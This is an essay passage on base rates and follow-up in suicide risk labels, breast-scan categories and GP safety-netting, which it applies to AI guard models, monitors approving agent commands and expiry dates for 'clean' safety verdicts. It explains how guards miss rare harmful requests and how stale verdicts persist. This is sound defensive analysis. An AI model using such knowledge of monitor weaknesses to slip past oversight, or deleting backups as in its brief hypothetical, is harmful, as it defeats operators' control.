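In England, 35.5 of every 100,000 people using mental health services died by suicide in 2023. The table applies the ratio from Large and colleagues, 6.1, to 100,000 patients and 36 deaths in a year. (The ratio comes from a follow-up of about five years, so using it for one year is a simplification.)

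| Patients labelled high risk | Deaths in the high-risk group | Deaths in the low-risk group | Low-risk group's share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9 | 27 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 15 | 21 | 60% |
| 20,000 | 22 | 14 | 40% |

Most deaths come from the low-risk group when clinicians label fewer than 1 / (1 + R) of their patients as high risk, where R is the high-risk group's death rate divided by the low-risk group's. Here that threshold is 14%. For the low-risk group to account for 81% of deaths, as in the inquiry, clinicians would have to label only about 3.7% of patients as high risk.

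In the middle row, 21 of the 90,000 patients labelled "low risk" die by suicide that year, so the label is right 99.98% of the time. The "high risk" label seems far less accurate, since only 15 of the 10,000 patients who receive it die by suicide. Yet the low-risk group has 21 of the 36 deaths. When harmful requests are rare, a guard model can likewise be right in nearly all of its "safe" verdicts and still miss many of the harmful requests.

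Newer methods haven't solved the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies and found negative likelihood ratios between 0.2 and 0.6. This ratio is the same as the multiplier used for guard models, so "low risk" from one of these algorithms is roughly as informative as "safe" from the guards Hu tested, whose multipliers ranged from 0.13 to 0.60.

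A "low risk" label can be useful even when the patient's risk is still high. Spittal and colleagues take the risk of suicide in the year after discharge from a psychiatric hospital to be about 0.5%. If an algorithm labels a discharged patient as low risk, that patient's risk is still between 0.1% and 0.3%, roughly three to eight times the average for everyone using mental health services in England. "Low" means low compared with other discharged patients, but someone who reads the label later may not know that.

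Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They write in their summary that the algorithms wrongly classify as low risk more than half of those who later harm themselves or die, but their pooled miss rates range from 18% to 55%. Some of the lower rates may come from case-control studies, a design they criticise for exaggerating accuracy. Where a study gave several cut-offs, they used the one at the 95th percentile of risk, which flags about one patient in twenty. A lower cut-off would miss fewer people and flag many more, so part of the miss rate reflects the chosen threshold.

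### Someone still has to allocate scarce care

Abolishing the "low risk" label does not ease the shortage of therapists. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that good risk assessment tools could help services direct limited resources, and that NICE dismissed them on very little evidence. NICE's review included two studies, both of which compared predictions by different kinds of staff. Neither tested whether using a tool changes what happens to patients. The NICE committee relied mainly on its members' experience and decided it did not need to recommend further research.

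The committee's main fear was that services would use a low score to refuse care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept this concern as valid but point out that nobody has tested whether services refuse care more often with a tool than without one. A clinician without a tool can still privately judge a patient to be low risk and send them home. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also object that NHS England's 2025 guidance extended the advice from people who have self-harmed to mental health patients in general without a new review of the evidence.

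Fazel has a stake in this argument, having helped develop some of the tools. Much of the evidence on the other side shares an author, Kapur, who worked on the inquiry report, the review by Spittal and colleagues and both of the studies in NICE's review. Seyedsalehi and Fazel don't want services to adopt tools before proper trials, and one such trial is under way in American mental health clinics.

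The arithmetic supports part of their case. Suppose the service in the middle row of the table can give intensive aftercare to 10,000 patients, and that this aftercare prevents one in five of the deaths that would otherwise occur among them. If the service chose the patients at random, they would include about 4 of the 36 people who would otherwise die, and the aftercare would prevent less than one death. If it chose them by the label, they would include 15 of the 36, and the aftercare would prevent three deaths. The label is therefore useful for choosing who gets extra care.

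But 21 of the 36 deaths are in the group that got nothing extra. If a brief follow-up for all 100,000 patients prevented one in ten deaths, it would prevent 3.6, slightly more than the targeted programme. These effect sizes are invented, and whether any affordable follow-up is that effective would have to be tested. Spittal and colleagues cite evidence that cognitive behavioural therapy helps people who have self-harmed even when they aren't selected for being at high risk, and they recommend a needs assessment and proven aftercare for every patient who has self-harmed.

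The two positions differ less than they seem to. A service can use a score to choose who gets a scarce place in a programme without using it to decide who goes home with no plan. An AI operator can likewise use a guard's scores to choose which requests its reviewers read first, while keeping logs, limits on what an agent can access and random audits for everything else.

### Breast scans and the six-month appointment

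Radiologists who read breast scans use a label set that ties each finding to a next step. The American College of Radiology's system, known as BI-RADS, has these main categories (another covers cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed):

| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Take more images or find earlier ones to compare |
| 1 | Negative | Return for routine screening |
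| 2 | Benign finding | Return for routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign, with a chance of cancer of no more than 2% | Take another scan in about six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Take a tissue sample |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer, with a chance of at least 95% | Take a tissue sample |

Category 0 keeps a scan that the radiologist couldn't interpret from passing as clear, just as "not analysed" does for an unfinished file scan. Categories 1 and 2 lead to the same action, so a program that stored only actions would merge them. Because they are separate, the next radiologist knows that someone has already seen the lump and judged it benign.

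Category 3 shows how a follow-up can justify a label that would otherwise be too risky. Suppose a cancer left until the next routine screening does 100 units of harm, a cancer found at six months does 20, and a needless biopsy does 1. For a patient with a 2% chance of cancer, returning to routine screening would do 2 units of harm on average (0.02 × 100), and a biopsy would do 0.98 (0.98 × 1). Waiting six months would do 0.4 (0.02 × 20), plus the burden of the extra scan. Waiting is the best choice if that burden is below 0.58 units.

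The calculation holds only if the patient comes back. If nobody books the second scan, category 3 reassures the patient without any follow-up, and the average harm returns to 2. A clinic therefore has to track missed appointments as well as assign the category. The six-month interval depends on how fast the disease develops, since a longer wait would require fewer scans but find cancers later.

### Telling people when to come back

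Doctors often can't schedule a second examination for everyone with a cough or a headache, so they ask the patient to watch for changes. British GPs call this safety-netting. Good advice includes how long the symptoms should last, which changes would be worrying, and where to go if they appear. If a doctor adds "come back if the fever lasts more than three days" to "it's probably a virus", a parent knows when to stop relying on the reassurance.

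This works best when the patient can notice the change and act on it. A person with worsening depression may do neither, which is one reason for a service to make the next contact itself. England now requires follow-up within 72 hours of discharge from a psychiatric hospital. Appleby and colleagues found that deaths in the first week after discharge peaked on days 3 and 5 between 2013 and 2016, but on days 4 and 6 between 2020 and 2023. They worry that the early contact has postponed some deaths without preventing them, and advise staff to use it to anticipate imminent deterioration. The change could be due to chance, since only about 20 people died on each of the later peak days over four years. Still, if a service records the call as "completed" and closes the case, it is giving the same all-clear three days later.

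### An expiry date for an AI verdict

An AI verdict can become outdated when something changes, as a triage level does when a patient gets worse. A "clean" verdict on an agent's skill should lapse when the publisher edits the skill or the scanner gets new rules. One of the security tools Evron studied kept old "clean" verdicts through updates that could have changed them. Approval of `make migrate` should cover only the version of the script that the monitor examined. In a chat, a harmless question about a chemical may need another look once the user asks how to release it in a crowded room, so the check on the later message should include the earlier ones.

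Some verdicts also need a review date, because the danger can grow even if the item stays the same. If a model can handle only tasks half as long as an attack requires, the developer's safety margin is about four months, so an all-clear for the whole product line should be reviewed well before then. The tested model needs a new evaluation sooner if someone gives it better tools. Writing the review date beside the result takes almost no effort, but someone has to be responsible for what happens if the date passes. The cautious default is to treat the model as untested and restore the safeguards that the old result had made unnecessary.

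A later recheck helps only if something can still be done. Doctors can wait six months to recheck a probably benign lump because treatment usually still works if it turns out to be cancer. Once a chatbot has given someone dangerous instructions, rescanning the conversation can't take them back, though it may help the operator find an account that is still asking for more. If an agent is about to delete a company's only backup, the extra check has to happen before the command runs, because even a minute later would be too late.
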